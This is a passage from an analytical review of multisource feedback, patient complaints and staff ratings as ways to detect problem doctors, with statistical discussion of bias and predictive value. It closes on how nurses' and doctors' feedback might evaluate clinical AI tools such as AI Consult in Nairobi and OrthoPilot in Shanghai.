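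Trained coders sorted the reports into four types: unsafe care, disrespectful communication, lack of integrity and failure to take responsibility. In one report, a doctor wiped the lens of a bronchoscope on the bedsheets before using it on the patient. In another, a doctor told a coworker to invent patients so that the schedule would look full. An expert who read only the medical record would probably not learn of either incident.

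| Coworker reports in the previous 36 months | Patients | Patients with any complication | Adjusted complication rate, compared with no reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,916 | 10.7% | – |
| 1 to 3 | 2,650 | 12.6% | 14.3% higher |
| 4 or more | 2,087 | 14.1% | 11.9% higher |

The unadjusted rates rose with the number of reports, but surgeons with more reports also had sicker patients and longer operations. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the excess for surgeons with four or more reports shrank from 32% to 12%. The overall association was borderline (P = .05), and patients of the most-reported surgeons did no worse than those in the middle group. If unprofessional behaviour causes complications, we would expect the most-reported surgeons to have the worst results, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that they do. The groups did not differ significantly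 in deaths, repeat operations or readmissions.

The evidence is probably weaker than the P value suggests. The analysis treated the 13,653 patients as independent, but the reports were about their surgeons, and there were only 202 surgeons. If one surgeon's patients tend to have similar results, the data contain less information than they would if the patients were independent. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they could not account for each surgeon's volume and mix of cases, and that other differences between patients may have influenced the results.

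Rudeness could plausibly harm patients. Cooper and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which neonatal teams diagnosed and treated a simulated complication less well after exposure to a rude consultant. If a surgeon has shouted at a nurse, the nurse may also hesitate to speak up the next time a patient deteriorates.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Use of Unsolicited Patient Observations to Identify Surgeons With Increased Risk* (Cooper, Guillamondegui and colleagues, 2017), used complaints from patients. It followed 32,125 patients at seven academic medical centres and counted complaints about each surgeon in the 24 months before the operation. The adjusted complication rate was 13.9% higher for patients of surgeons in the top quarter for complaints than for patients of those in the bottom quarter. The association was statistically significant (P = .03) but small,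 with an odds ratio of 1.0063. If that ratio refers to one extra complaint, ten more complaints correspond to about 6% higher odds of a complication. The Vanderbilt Center for Patient and Professional Advocacy, where several of the researchers work, funded both studies.

Both studies counted only earlier reports, so a complication in a study patient could not have prompted the reports about that patient's surgeon. But a surgeon who takes on difficult cases may attract complaints and have more complications year after year without being a worse surgeon.

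Neither kind of report would reliably identify individual dangerous surgeons. In the coworker study, 86% of patients whose surgeon had four or more reports had no complication, and 60% of the patients who had a complication were treated by a surgeon with no reports. Many complications have nothing to do with the surgeon's conduct, so no count of reports could predict them all.

Reporting systems also miss most events. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a systematic review, describes a comparison across 211 surgical cases. Safety observers recorded 65 events per 100 cases, while staff recorded 7 on handwritten cards and 1 in the electronic system. Many surgeons with no reports have therefore probably behaved in a way that could have been reported but wasn't. If so, some of them belong in the groups with reports, and misplacing them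 would make the link between reports and complications look weaker than it is.

### Why patients' complaints may reveal more than their questionnaires

Patients' complaints are related to complications, yet patients' questionnaires barely picked out doctors under suspicion. This may be partly because a questionnaire samples too few patients to catch rare behaviour. Suppose a doctor treats one patient in a hundred badly. A sample of 34 patients, the number recommended in the GMC study, has only a 29% chance of including anyone who was treated badly (1 − 0.99³⁴). Over two years the same doctor might see 3,000 patients and treat 30 of them badly. If one in ten of those complained, the hospital would have three complaints on file. A clinical AI system that failed one patient in a hundred would pose the same sampling problem.

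Averaging hides a mistreated patient's rating even when the sample includes it. If 33 patients give the doctor an average of 4.8, the mean in the GMC survey, and the mistreated patient gives 1, the doctor's mean falls to 4.69. That drop of 0.11 is smaller than the 0.13 margin of error on a score from 34 patients. A complaints file records bad encounters without averaging them with the ratings of satisfied patients.

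Patients may also rate a doctor too early to know about a problem. Doctors in the GMC survey handed out the patient forms straight after the consultation, before a missed diagnosis or an infection could come to light, whereas patients can complain months later. Even then, many patients do not recognise clinical harm. *The Postsurgical Clavien–Dindo Classification in Minor Surgery Can Improve Perception and Communication*, a study of eyelid operations, reports that 36.8% of surgeons but only 3.5% of patients were dissatisfied where a complication had occurred.

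People who volunteer an opinion also differ from those who answer when asked. *But His Yelp Reviews Are Awful!* examined 806 online reviews of general surgeons in Los Angeles, and 15.6% were negative. On the GMC patient form, fewer than 1% of answers were less than satisfactory. A third of the negative remarks on Yelp concerned the surgeon's manner, and about a fifth concerned clinical outcomes. But only 51 of the 146 surgeons had any reviews, so a surgeon with no criticism usually had no reviews at all.

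The contrast between complaints and questionnaires may be smaller than it looks, because researchers have tested them in different ways. Archer and McAvoy looked at whether patients gave poor ratings to about 68 doctors. The complaints study looked for a difference in complications among 32,125 patients and found one of about 14%. A study of 68 doctors would have almost no chance of detecting an effect of that size. To find out whether complaints are the better signal, researchers would need to collect complaints and questionnaire ratings for the same doctors and compare each with the same outcome.

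### Asking raters to state a concern

A questionnaire can have some of the advantages of a complaint. The Team Assessment of Behaviour (TAB) form asks colleagues whether they have "no concern", "some concern" or "major concern" about a trainee's relationships with patients, verbal communication, teamwork and accessibility. Raters who have a concern must describe it. The form has only one passing category, so raters don't have to decide whether a trainee is good or very good. Whitehouse, Hassell and colleagues first tried it with 440 assessments of 30 doctors in two UK hospital trusts (*Development and reliability testing of TAB a form for 360° assessment*, 2005). According to Health Education England's *Team Assessment of Behaviour (TAB)*, the form is now the multisource feedback tool for UK foundation doctors, who are in their first two years after medical school.

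*Team Assessment Behaviour (TAB) as an assessment tool* (Pant, Nesargikar and Cocker, 2009) describes how TAB works. The trainee gives the TAB form to at least 15 colleagues and needs at least 10 back, including three from doctors and five from other health professionals. An educational supervisor reads the forms together, summarises any weaknesses and agrees on a plan with the trainee, none of which requires averaging the ratings.

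Suppose nine colleagues give a trainee 5 out of 5 for teamwork and the tenth gives 2. The mean is 4.7, slightly above the average colleague score in the GMC survey, so a report based on means would show nothing unusual. On the TAB form, the tenth colleague would tick "some concern" and explain why. The supervisor might decide the concern came from a personal quarrel, or recognise a problem others had mentioned in passing.

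The developers field-tested the TAB form on 171 volunteer trainees in four hospitals, who received 1,378 assessments. *360 degree assessment (multisource feedback) of UK trainee doctors* (2007) reports that 21% of trainees received one rating of "some concern" and 15% received more than one concern. These results do not prove that TAB makes raters more candid, because raters may have criticised doctors about as often on the GMC form. Doctors in the GMC survey had about 16 colleague forms each, with 18 core questions per form, or nearly 290 answers. Even if only 0.5% of those answers were less than satisfactory, doctors would average more than one each. The difference is that a supervisor sees each criticism made on TAB.

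When concerns are counted, adding raters also adds false alarms. If each rater has a 2% chance of raising an unfounded concern, a good trainee has an 18% chance of receiving at least one from 10 raters and a 26% chance from 15. Requiring two concerns before acting cuts the risk with 10 raters to 1.6%, but it also misses more real problems. A trainee whose behaviour would worry one rater in four has a 94% chance of receiving at least one concern from 10 raters, but a 76% chance of receiving at least two. These figures assume that raters judge independently. Some staff groups also raise concerns more readily than others.

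Nobody has shown that the trainees whom raters raised concerns about were the ones with real problems. Only 23% of educational supervisors in the field test learned anything new about their trainees. If the other supervisors already knew about the problems, that suggests the raters were right, but it also means the form added little. Pant and colleagues note that the developers had not compared TAB with another measure of the same behaviour, that the form does not cover clinical skills, and that trainees choose almost all of their own raters.

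### What a flag is worth

Few doctors have serious problems, so a scheme that rarely makes mistakes about good doctors can still flag more good doctors than bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 doctors have real problems and that the scheme wrongly flags 1% of the other 980, or about 10 doctors. If its sensitivity is 28%, as in Archer and McAvoy's study, it finds five or six of the 20. It then flags about 15 doctors in total, of whom 36% have a real problem. If its sensitivity is 50%, it finds 10 of the 20, and about half of its flags are correct.

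In general, if p is the share of doctors with problems, s is the sensitivity and f is the share of other doctors wrongly flagged,

positive predictive value = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

| Sensitivity | Other doctors wrongly flagged | Problem doctors found, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 1% | 5.6 | 9.8 | 36% |
| 50% | 1% | 10 | 9.8 | 51% |
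| 28% | 5% | 5.6 | 49 | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 10 | 49 | 17% |

The false-alarm rate matters more here than the sensitivity, and it also affects who should choose the raters. Raising sensitivity from 28% to 50% helps only if the harsher raters don't wrongly flag many more good doctors. If they flag more than about 1.8% of good doctors, compared with 1% under the gentler system, a smaller share of their flags will be correct, even though they find more of the doctors with problems. Archer and McAvoy's results include no false-alarm rate for raters named by a referring body, so we can't tell whether those raters would exceed 1.8%.

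Patient questionnaires do much worse on the same assumptions. Finding one doctor out of 68 is a sensitivity of about 1.5%, so on average they would find 0.3 of the 20 doctors. About 3% of their flags would be correct, compared with 2% for doctors picked at random.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is optimistic for the rules that real schemes use. In the GMC survey, Campbell and colleagues found that 19% of doctors with at least 15 colleague forms had an unusually low score on at least one of the 18 core questions. Among doctors with at least 35 patient forms, 9% had an unusually low score on at least one of the nine questions. If a rule flags 20% of doctors and only 2% have serious problems, at most one flag in ten can be correct. Alberta could accept a flag rate of 20% because its first response was a telephone call, and because it was also looking for weaknesses much more common than dangerous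 practice. Campbell and colleagues suggested a graded response for the GMC, in which only doctors more than three standard deviations below the mean on a question would be advised to have further testing.

A good score provides only limited reassurance. In the example with 28% sensitivity, about 985 doctors receive no flag, and 14 of them have real problems. An unflagged doctor therefore has about a 1.5% chance of having a problem, down from 2% before the ratings.

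## What distorts the ratings

Adding raters reduces the random error in a doctor's score, but it doesn't remove a bias that pushes the score in the same direction whichever raters take part. The generalizability coefficient (G) can't detect such a bias either, because it treats any difference that repeats across raters as a real difference between doctors. If every group of patients marks psychiatrists down, that bias will make the scores look more reliable.

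### Leniency

Raters in the GMC survey gave almost every doctor high marks. Campbell and colleagues report that even the lowest-scoring doctor averaged 3.96 out of 5 from patients, just below "good".

Most of these volunteers may have been good doctors, but raters also have reasons to be generous. *Why are so few patients rating their physicians*, a qualitative study of German rating websites, lists 14 things that discourage patients from posting a rating. One participant found it easier to give a good rating than a bad one, because a bad one could damage the doctor so much. These patients had public websites in mind, so a confidential form should worry them less.

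Generous ratings shrink the differences between good doctors because the scale has an upper limit. Without that limit, equally generous raters would keep the doctors in order, and comparing each doctor with the average would correct for the generosity. But suppose two doctors should score 4.2 and 4.8 on a scale that stops at 5, and the raters add 0.6 to each. The doctors get 4.8 and 5.0, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2, and a comparison with the average can't restore it. Designers can leave more room at the top of the scale, as the Zurich form did, or ask for concerns instead of grades, as the Team Assessment of Behaviour (TAB) does, but neither change gives a reluctant rater a reason to be candid.

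### The doctor's job and the mix of patients

To look for bias, Campbell and colleagues tested whether they could predict a doctor's average score from facts about the doctor and the people who filled in the forms. The table gives the main results as the expected change in score when the other factors stay the same. For comparison, the standard deviation between doctors was 0.12 for patient scores and 0.19 for colleague scores.

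| Factor | Change in patient score | Change in colleague score |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist instead of general practitioner | −0.12 | No clear difference |
| Hospital physician instead of general practitioner | No clear difference | +0.09 |
| Trained in South Asia instead of the UK | −0.08 | No clear difference |
| Trained elsewhere in the European Economic Area | No clear difference | −0.09 |
| Trained in any other region | −0.06 | −0.06 |
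| Locum (temporary) post | No clear difference | −0.09 |
| 10 percentage points more patients who called the visit very important | +0.018 | – |
| 10 points more white patients | +0.015 | – |
| 10 points more patients seeing their usual doctor | +0.010 | – |
| 10 points more colleagues in daily or weekly contact | – | +0.014 |

The effect for psychiatrists is the largest, at about one standard deviation, but the estimate is based on only 24 psychiatrists, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.17 points. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both specialties, a scheme that flags scores more than two standard deviations below the general practitioners' mean would flag about 2% of general practitioners and 16% of psychiatrists.

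The mix of patients can matter nearly as much. Imagine two doctors who behave identically. In the first doctor's practice, 80% of patients are seeing their usual doctor and 75% call the visit very important. The second works in a walk-in clinic, where the figures are 20% and 50%. The model predicts that the second doctor will score 0.105 points lower (6 × 0.010 + 2.5 × 0.018), which is most of a standard deviation.

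Campbell and colleagues can't tell bias from real differences, because they had no independent measure of how the doctors behaved. Psychiatrists sometimes have to treat people against their will, which could lower their ratings even if they did nothing wrong, but they might also explain or listen less than other doctors. An accent could lower a doctor's ratings through prejudice, or because patients understood less of what the doctor said. The results for doctors trained abroad are also inconsistent. Patients gave lower scores to doctors trained in South Asia, but colleagues did not clearly do so. Colleagues gave lower scores to doctors trained in Europe outside the UK, but patients did not clearly do so. A general difference in performance should have shown up in both patients' and colleagues' ratings, though the two groups judge partly different things.

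Together, these factors predicted 21% of the variation in patient scores and 17% in colleague scores. If G is about 0.70, about 70% of the variation in patient scores would repeat with a different set of patients. Bias would account for at most about 30% of that repeatable part (0.21 / 0.70).

Campbell and colleagues suggest adjusting scores for the mix of patients. This would be fair to the doctor in the walk-in clinic, but it could also hide a real problem. Doctors with fewer white patients got lower scores. An adjustment corrects the error if this is because patients from different backgrounds use the scale differently, but if some doctors treat non-white patients worse, it raises the scores of the doctors the ratings should expose. Comparing psychiatrists only with other psychiatrists carries the same risk, and it requires enough psychiatrists to form a stable average.

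The effect of familiarity is uncertain too. British colleagues who had frequent contact with a doctor gave higher scores, but Hall et al. found the opposite in Alberta.

### Which colleagues fill in the forms

Some staff groups criticise more readily than others. *How ratings vary by staff group in multi-source feedback assessment* (Bullock, Hassell and colleagues, 2009) analysed TAB forms on which 1,928 assessors rated 226 junior doctors in hospitals in the English West Midlands. Other junior doctors were four times less likely to report a concern, and administrators and managers three times less likely. Consultants and sisters (senior nurses) were more likely to report one.

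A trainee could therefore avoid criticism by choosing raters who are less likely to raise concerns. Suppose a typical rater has an 8% chance of raising a concern about a certain trainee, and another junior doctor has a 2% chance. The trainee would then have a 57% chance of receiving at least one concern from ten typical raters, but only an 18% chance from ten fellow juniors.

It is unclear which groups are right. Junior doctors may protect their friends, and administrators may see too little of a trainee to notice a problem. Consultants may be better judges, or just stricter. In the GMC survey, Campbell and colleagues likewise found that managers and health professionals who weren't doctors gave higher ratings than medical colleagues on some questions. Yet the share of each profession among a doctor's raters did not predict the doctor's average score. The scheme asked every doctor to name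 equal numbers of medical and other colleagues, so the mixes may have been too similar for a difference to appear. Using the same mix of raters for everyone is an easy correction that works whichever group is right.

Doctors who must include raters from particular professions can still choose the friendliest nurse on the ward. Brown, Drury and colleagues (2014), in *An Investigation into the use of multi-source feedback*, asked specialist trainees to give one mini-PAT form to a colleague of their choice and another to their clinical supervisor. Across 40 pairs of forms, the chosen colleagues gave significantly higher marks than the supervisors did for clinical care, good medical practice, teaching, relationships with patients and the overall impression.

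The trainees hadn't chosen these supervisors, but the supervisors were also senior, and Bullock's results suggest that consultants would have rated trainees more harshly anyway. A clean test would compare nurses the trainee chose with nurses someone else chose.

A programme can also choose the raters itself instead of leaving the choice to the doctor. *Exploring gender bias in nursing evaluations of emergency medicine residents* (Brucker, Whitaker and colleagues, 2019) describes a residency in Indiana where administrative staff assigned nurses to rate residents. About 40 requests per resident produced only 10 to 18 completed forms, and some of the nurses may hardly have known the resident they were rating. Assigned raters are less likely to be the doctor's friends, but they may also know less about the doctor's work.

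### Gender and race

Brucker and colleagues used the Indiana forms to look for gender bias. On the numerical questions in 1,112 evaluations, nurses rated women as less professional towards nurses and less effective as team leaders than men, and were less comfortable with women treating the nurses' relatives. Nurses also wrote comments on 332 of the forms. The researchers removed names and pronouns before coding each comment as positive, neutral or negative. Among comments on ability, 51% of those about women were negative, compared with 20% of those about men. For work ethic, the figures were 57% and 24%. Women and men did not differ significantly on examinations or on the programme's assessments of their progress.

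These gaps are large, but they rest on few comments. Only about a third of the comments mentioned ability, and about a sixth, or roughly 55, mentioned work ethic. The researchers had expected to find the bias in comments on interpersonal skills, but 72% of those comments were positive for each sex. They also acknowledge that equal exam scores don't prove equal performance at the bedside.

A smaller study at Yale had similar results. Bod, Chandler and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Nursing Assessment of Emergency Medicine Residents*, analysed 325 nurses' assessments of 61 residents. Women averaged 3.62 out of 5 for bedside manner and men 4.1. Women also scored lower on the other four questions, but those differences were not significant. With five independent questions, there is a 23% chance that at least one would reach significance by luck.

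Other evidence conflicts with this. *From the eye of the nurses* (Ogunyemi, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2009) examined 1,642 nurses' evaluations of 26 residents and found that men received more negative ratings. With so few residents, one or two unpopular men could have produced that result. In the much larger GMC survey, a doctor's sex did not independently predict scores from patients or colleagues. Nurses' bias may depend on the specialty and the hospital. In *The Role of Gender in Nurse-Resident Interactions*, female residents reported more often than male residents that others trusted them less and raised concerns about them with superiors. Such bias could affect complaints as well as questionnaires.

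The best evidence on race comes from ratings by US residency programmes, not by nurses. *Adoption of Internal Medicine Milestone Ratings and Changes in Bias* (Gray, Lipner and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings of 59,835 residents' medical knowledge with the residents' scores on the national certification examination, an independent measure of the kind the GMC researchers lacked. From 2008 to 2013, programmes rated Black and Latino residents 0.40 standard deviations lower than white residents with the same examination results and similar backgrounds. They rated US-born Asian residents 0.24 lower and Asian residents born elsewhere 0.36 lower.

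The programmes then adopted a new system called Milestones. Committees replaced programme directors who had rated alone, and the rating scales became more explicit, according to *U.S.-Born Black Medical Residents Continue to Face Bias in Medical Education* (2023), a summary from ABIM, the board that sets the examination. The gaps fell below 0.15 standard deviations for every group except US-born Black residents. Under the old system, a resident from that group with average knowledge would have received a rating at the 32nd percentile. With the remaining gap of 0.26 standard deviations, the same resident would be rated at about the 40th.

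This is the strongest evidence that a scheme's design can reduce bias. But the committees and the new scales were introduced together, so it is unclear which helped, and something else may have changed at the same time. The problem also persists. *Sex, Race, and Ethnicity Differences Among Residents* found that the odds of a rating in the top fifth were 32% lower for residents from underrepresented groups and 33% lower for Asian residents than for white residents, after adjusting for sex and licensing examination scores.

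### One impression colouring every answer

A nurse who likes a doctor may give the doctor high marks for everything, including work the nurse has never seen. Psychologists call this the halo effect. It may explain why most of the coworkers in Novara were willing to rate a resident's diagnoses.

Ogunyemi and colleagues' figures fit this pattern. Nurses' marks for communication with patients, dealings with peers and professionalism correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.80, while nurses' and faculty members' evaluations correlated at only about 0.1. The low correlation between the two groups is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks, because single forms are so noisy. If a nurse's form has a reliability of 0.26 and a doctor's 0.13, as in the Dutch study, the two would correlate at only 0.18 even if both groups were judging exactly the same thing. But if that noise affected each question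 separately, nurses' marks for the three qualities would not correlate so strongly. The noise seems to affect the whole form at once, as it would if each nurse had a single general impression of the resident.

Campbell and colleagues found a similar pattern in the GMC colleague form. Answers to its 18 questions clustered into only two broad groups, one covering clinical, interpersonal and organisational skills and the other covering probity and health. Answers about prescribing, teaching and time management therefore give much less separate information than the form's length suggests. This might be a halo effect, or doctors who are good at one of these things may tend to be good at the others.

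A low mark on one question is poor evidence about that skill. A doctor with a low mark for record keeping may keep good records but have annoyed the people who were asked. Asking about specific events, and asking each group only about what it sees, should reduce the effect of general impressions on the ratings.

Raters can also change their minds. *Adjustment of Assessors’ First Impressions Differs by Student Ethnicity* found that assessors of medical students revised both good and poor first impressions when a student's performance changed. They revised their impressions more for students from ethnic minorities, but did not give those students lower first or final ratings.

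### Fear of reprisal

Patients may hold back criticism because they will need the same staff again. In *PReSaFe*, a study of why patients do or don't give feedback on safety, one woman described complaining about a painful epidural. She said the nurse responsible lost her job, and a senior nurse who had relied on that nurse for lifts to work then treated her badly on several later visits. "You just don't complain anymore," she said. Other participants saw no reason to fear reprisals, and interviews like these can't show how much the fear changes average scores.

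In the GMC survey, patients who returned their forms by post gave less favourable answers on some questions. They may have felt freer to criticise once they had left the building, or unhappy patients may have been more likely to take the form home.

Staff may also fear retaliation. *Physician Specialty Differences in Unprofessional Behaviors Observed and Reported by Coworkers*, a study of reports about more than 35,000 physicians, lists this fear among the reasons some misconduct may have gone unreported, but did not measure it.

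The usual remedy is anonymity, which has drawbacks. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* surveyed physicians about anonymous reports and the closer scrutiny that US hospitals can impose on a doctor. Many respondents thought such systems had a place but that colleagues abused them to retaliate. These are the opinions of people who might be reported, although 19% never had been. Anonymity also makes bias harder to study. Brucker and colleagues could not check whether male and female nurses rated women differently, because the forms did not identify the nurses.

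### Which biases would remain if the rated party were an AI system

All of these studies concern ratings of people, so applying them to an AI system requires inference. Friendship should largely disappear as a bias, because a nurse has no reason to protect a documentation system's feelings or career. The system also doesn't choose its own raters, but the company that sells it might, by collecting feedback only at hospitals where the installation went well. Prejudice about a doctor's sex, race or training should also matter much less, unless the designers give the system a human name or voice.

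The people responsible for an AI system can take revenge on a patient who criticises it, even though the software can't. *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents*, an interview study, found that professional hierarchy and managers' attitudes affect whether hospital staff report problems with devices. Staff tended to expect nurses to do the reporting, and doctors often played a smaller part. A nurse who criticises an AI system may in effect be criticising the manager who introduced it.

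The mix of patients would still distort the scores. Suppose a hospital uses the same system in two clinics, and the share of patients who consider their visit very important is 50 percentage points higher in the first. If patients rated the system as they rated British doctors, the first clinic's score would be 0.09 points higher. A hospital that compared an old version in one clinic with a new version in the other could mistake such a difference for an improvement. Part of the leniency would probably remain too, because some people tick "good" out of habit, even with no doctor to be kind to. A halo effect also seems likely, since a nurse who likes how clearly a system writes may also give it high marks for accuracy.

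Rating AI could also introduce new biases. Some people assume that a computer is right, and a patient who believes wrong advice will rate it highly. Others distrust automation and may mark down a system that works well. A widely reported failure elsewhere could also change these attitudes and lower a system's scores even though the system itself hasn't changed.

Staff who fear for their jobs have a reason to rate a system harshly. That fear would probably be strongest among those whose work the system does, such as secretaries who type clinic letters. Secretaries are also the people most likely to notice mistakes in those letters, so a low score from them alone could reflect either fear or bad letters. Asking them for examples would help, because somebody can check a letter against the recording or the patient's record.

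Pressure from an employer would push scores up. A hospital that has paid for a system and told its staff to use it may not welcome poor ratings, and staff may know this. An anonymous questionnaire run by an outside body, which NHS England already expects for doctors, would give staff some protection. It would protect them less if the hospital still chose who received the questionnaire.

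## What nurses and doctors notice in the clinical AI they work with

Staff who use a clinical AI system may know about late alerts and quiet corrections that don't appear in a transcript. They may also know whether colleagues read its advice, and which patients gave up on the system without leaving a transcript.

Two large trials, in Nairobi and Shanghai, provide the most detailed evidence. Researchers in Nairobi watched clinicians at work and logged how they responded to alerts, while those in Shanghai gave questionnaires to doctors, nurses and patients. Neither trial compared staff ratings with expert review of the same outputs, so we can't say how many failures staff would catch that experts miss.

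### Advice that arrives too late

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, where patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at these clinics of AI Consult, a tool that checks the clinician's notes during the visit. When the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers optional advice. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem, such as an unnecessary antibiotic, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

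From January to April 2025, Penda gave the AI Consult tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

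Before this rollout, Penda's quality team audited 100 cases from an earlier version of the system and scored 85 of the outputs 4 or 5 out of 5. It rated another 14 neutral and none harmful, and one case had too few notes to assess. The team also tested the new version extensively, but the testing missed a fault that Penda staff found when they shadowed clinicians at every clinic during the first month. So many clinicians were using the tool at once that its advice came back too slowly to be useful. Experts who only rated the advice afterwards could have missed this too. Penda rewrote the code and cut the average response time to under three seconds.

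Live use revealed this failure after earlier checks had missed it, but Penda found it by watching people work, and we don't know whether a questionnaire would have picked it up. Penda also learned from online surveys and group discussions, where clinicians' comments helped the team stop the tool from requesting tests that the clinics couldn't perform. A reviewer who didn't know what equipment a clinic had might have marked such a request as good advice.

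Advice could also come too late even when the software was fast. In an early design, the check ran when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Some clinicians wrote up their visits afterwards, so a patient might already have gone to collect the medicine when the warning appeared. Penda moved the checks earlier and coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit.

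The first design showed nothing when the model flagged no problems, and clinicians lost time waiting in case an alert was on its way. A reviewer would have found no faulty output, because showing no alert was correct. Penda added the green tick to prevent this waiting.

### Good alerts that clinicians ignored

Penda also measured whether clinicians acted on the alerts. When a clinician corrects the problem behind a red alert, the software checks the record again, and the alert will probably turn yellow or green. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the last check on at least one part of the record was red. The software also ran silently for clinicians without the tool and logged the alerts they would have seen. Their left-in-red rate showed how often problems stayed in the record without a warning.

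At first, the alerts made little difference, and both groups left about 35% to 40% of visits in red. Penda's team reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, so poor alerts did not explain the problem. Penda then sped up the software, appointed a champion at each clinic and showed clinicians how their own rates compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits left in red fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

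The tool's reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4% in the first month to 13% in the main period, and its reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6% to 16%. The confidence intervals overlap, so chance may explain some of the growth, and Penda was still adjusting the tool's thresholds during the first month. Still, the results suggest that a hospital could carefully review and approve a system's advice but get little benefit because staff don't act on it.

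A log can show that a clinician left an alert unresolved, but not why. The clinician may have missed the alert, closed it unread or disagreed with it. Staff could explain the reason if asked.

Some of those who disagreed were probably right. The independent doctors found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the diagnosis was left in red and 21% of those where it was left in green. The diagnosis alerts were therefore informative, but the doctors found no meaningful diagnostic error in more than half of the red visits. Red alerts about the choice of tests were uninformative, since the doctors found errors in 29% of red visits and 31% of green ones.

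The doctors' judgements were also noisy. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance, between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Expert review of AI therefore needs several raters per case, for much the same reason that multisource feedback needs several raters per doctor.

In a survey, the clinicians were more positive about the tool than their behaviour suggested. Of the 57 clinicians with the tool, 36 answered, and all of them said it improved the quality of their care. Three-quarters called the improvement substantial. Yet clinicians with the tool still left about one visit in five in red. They may well have valued the tool and ignored some of its warnings, but a manager who saw only the survey would not have known about the ignored warnings. The clinicians who left the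 most visits in red got worse towards the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had disengaged. If so, they may also have been among the 21 who didn't answer.

Any member of Penda's staff can file a safety report, and the researchers found no reports of the tool's advice causing harm. This is limited reassurance, because the comparison across 211 surgical cases showed that hospital staff leave most safety events unreported.

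### OrthoPilot, rated by three groups

The Shanghai trial came closer to multisource feedback. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OrthoPilot, a language-model system that searches hospital records and medical literature, then drafts diagnoses, surgical plans, orders, discharge summaries and rehabilitation plans for orthopaedic patients. From September 2025 to April 2026, researchers randomly assigned 8,240 inpatients at Ruijin Hospital to standard care or care with OrthoPilot. Doctors made all final decisions.

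Forty-two doctors rated their workload with and without the system, and 75 nurses answered questions about their paperwork. Patients received a questionnaire at discharge, and 7,824 of them (95%) returned it.

| Rater group | Better with OrthoPilot | No significant change |
|---|---|---|
| 42 doctors | Mental demand (65 to 49 out of 100), effort (67 to 49), frustration (53 to 39), time pressure (63 to 58), own performance (59 to 66) | Physical demand |
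| 75 nurses | Time spent on documentation (3.93 to 2.95 on a six-step scale), burden of documentation (3.40 to 2.57 on a five-step scale) | Time taken to answer patients' questions |
| 7,824 patients | Share positive about the adequacy of information (56% to 66%), clarity of explanations (53% to 63%), rehabilitation guidance at discharge (52% to 61%) | Staff attitude, patience in answering, respect for patients' wishes |

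Documentation took nurses roughly three minutes less, since each step on their time scale covers three minutes. Doctors also spent less time on admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries, but not on entering orders. The hospital treated more patients per bed over the eight months, 13.06 compared with 11.90.

The staff ratings are more believable because some items didn't change. Doctors knew when they were using the system, and some may have rated it generously because they liked it. But if that had affected every answer, ratings of physical demand would probably have fallen too, and nurses would have reported answering patients faster. The team that built OrthoPilot also ran the trial, at a single hospital, so an independent trial elsewhere would be a stronger test.

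The share of positive answers from patients rose from 56% to 66%, and Li and colleagues report the P value only as below .05. With about 3,900 patients in each group, chance would almost never produce a rise that large, so the P value should be far below .001. This may be because they tested the full distribution of answers, not just the share of positive ones.

### A questionnaire with no question about errors

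None of these ratings shows whether OrthoPilot gave wrong advice. The trial's supplement (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *Evidence-grounded AI for longitudinal clinical management in musculoskeletal care*) lists all 27 questions. Doctors answered six about workload and four about how long their documents took. Nurses answered three, on the time they spent on documentation, how burdensome it was and how quickly they could answer patients. Patients answered 14 about satisfaction, communication and access to information. None of the questions is about mistakes, and none mentions the AI.

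Suppose a nurse had to correct a wrong drug dose in OrthoPilot's orders every morning. She could have reported only the time it took, and only as part of her total. If the system saved her ten minutes of typing but she spent four minutes on corrections, she would have reported a saving of six minutes. Workload can therefore fall while the system keeps making errors, as long as staff can fix them quickly, and we would also expect it to fall if staff stopped checking.

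Other parts of the project suggest there were errors to find. Twelve orthopaedic specialists reviewed the output of OrthoPilot's core language model in 691 cases, with three reviews of each case. They flagged 1.2% of the model's answers as critical errors, meaning advice that could directly harm a patient if nobody checked it. At that rate, if each of the roughly 4,120 patients in the OrthoPilot group had received one piece of advice, about 50 would have received dangerous advice. The true number could be lower, because the full system can look things up and scored much better than its core model on the researchers' benchmark. It could also be higher, because most patients probably received more than one piece of advice.

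The researchers also gave 30 doctors 1,870 complex cases to work through with and without OrthoPilot. The doctors' majority verdict included at least one wrong diagnosis in 22% of the cases without OrthoPilot and in 12% with it. That is a large improvement, but 221 cases still had an error.

In this project, expert review could find dangerous advice but staff feedback could not, possibly just because only the experts had a box for errors. The trial provides little evidence of what 75 nurses would have reported if asked.

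Experts have an advantage in spotting some faults. Li and colleagues describe a knee case in which the system rejected a diagnosis in its reasoning but then gave it as the final answer. A reviewer with the full reasoning can spot the contradiction, but a nurse who sees only the final answer would have to notice that it didn't fit the patient.

### Nurses who rated AI-written handoffs

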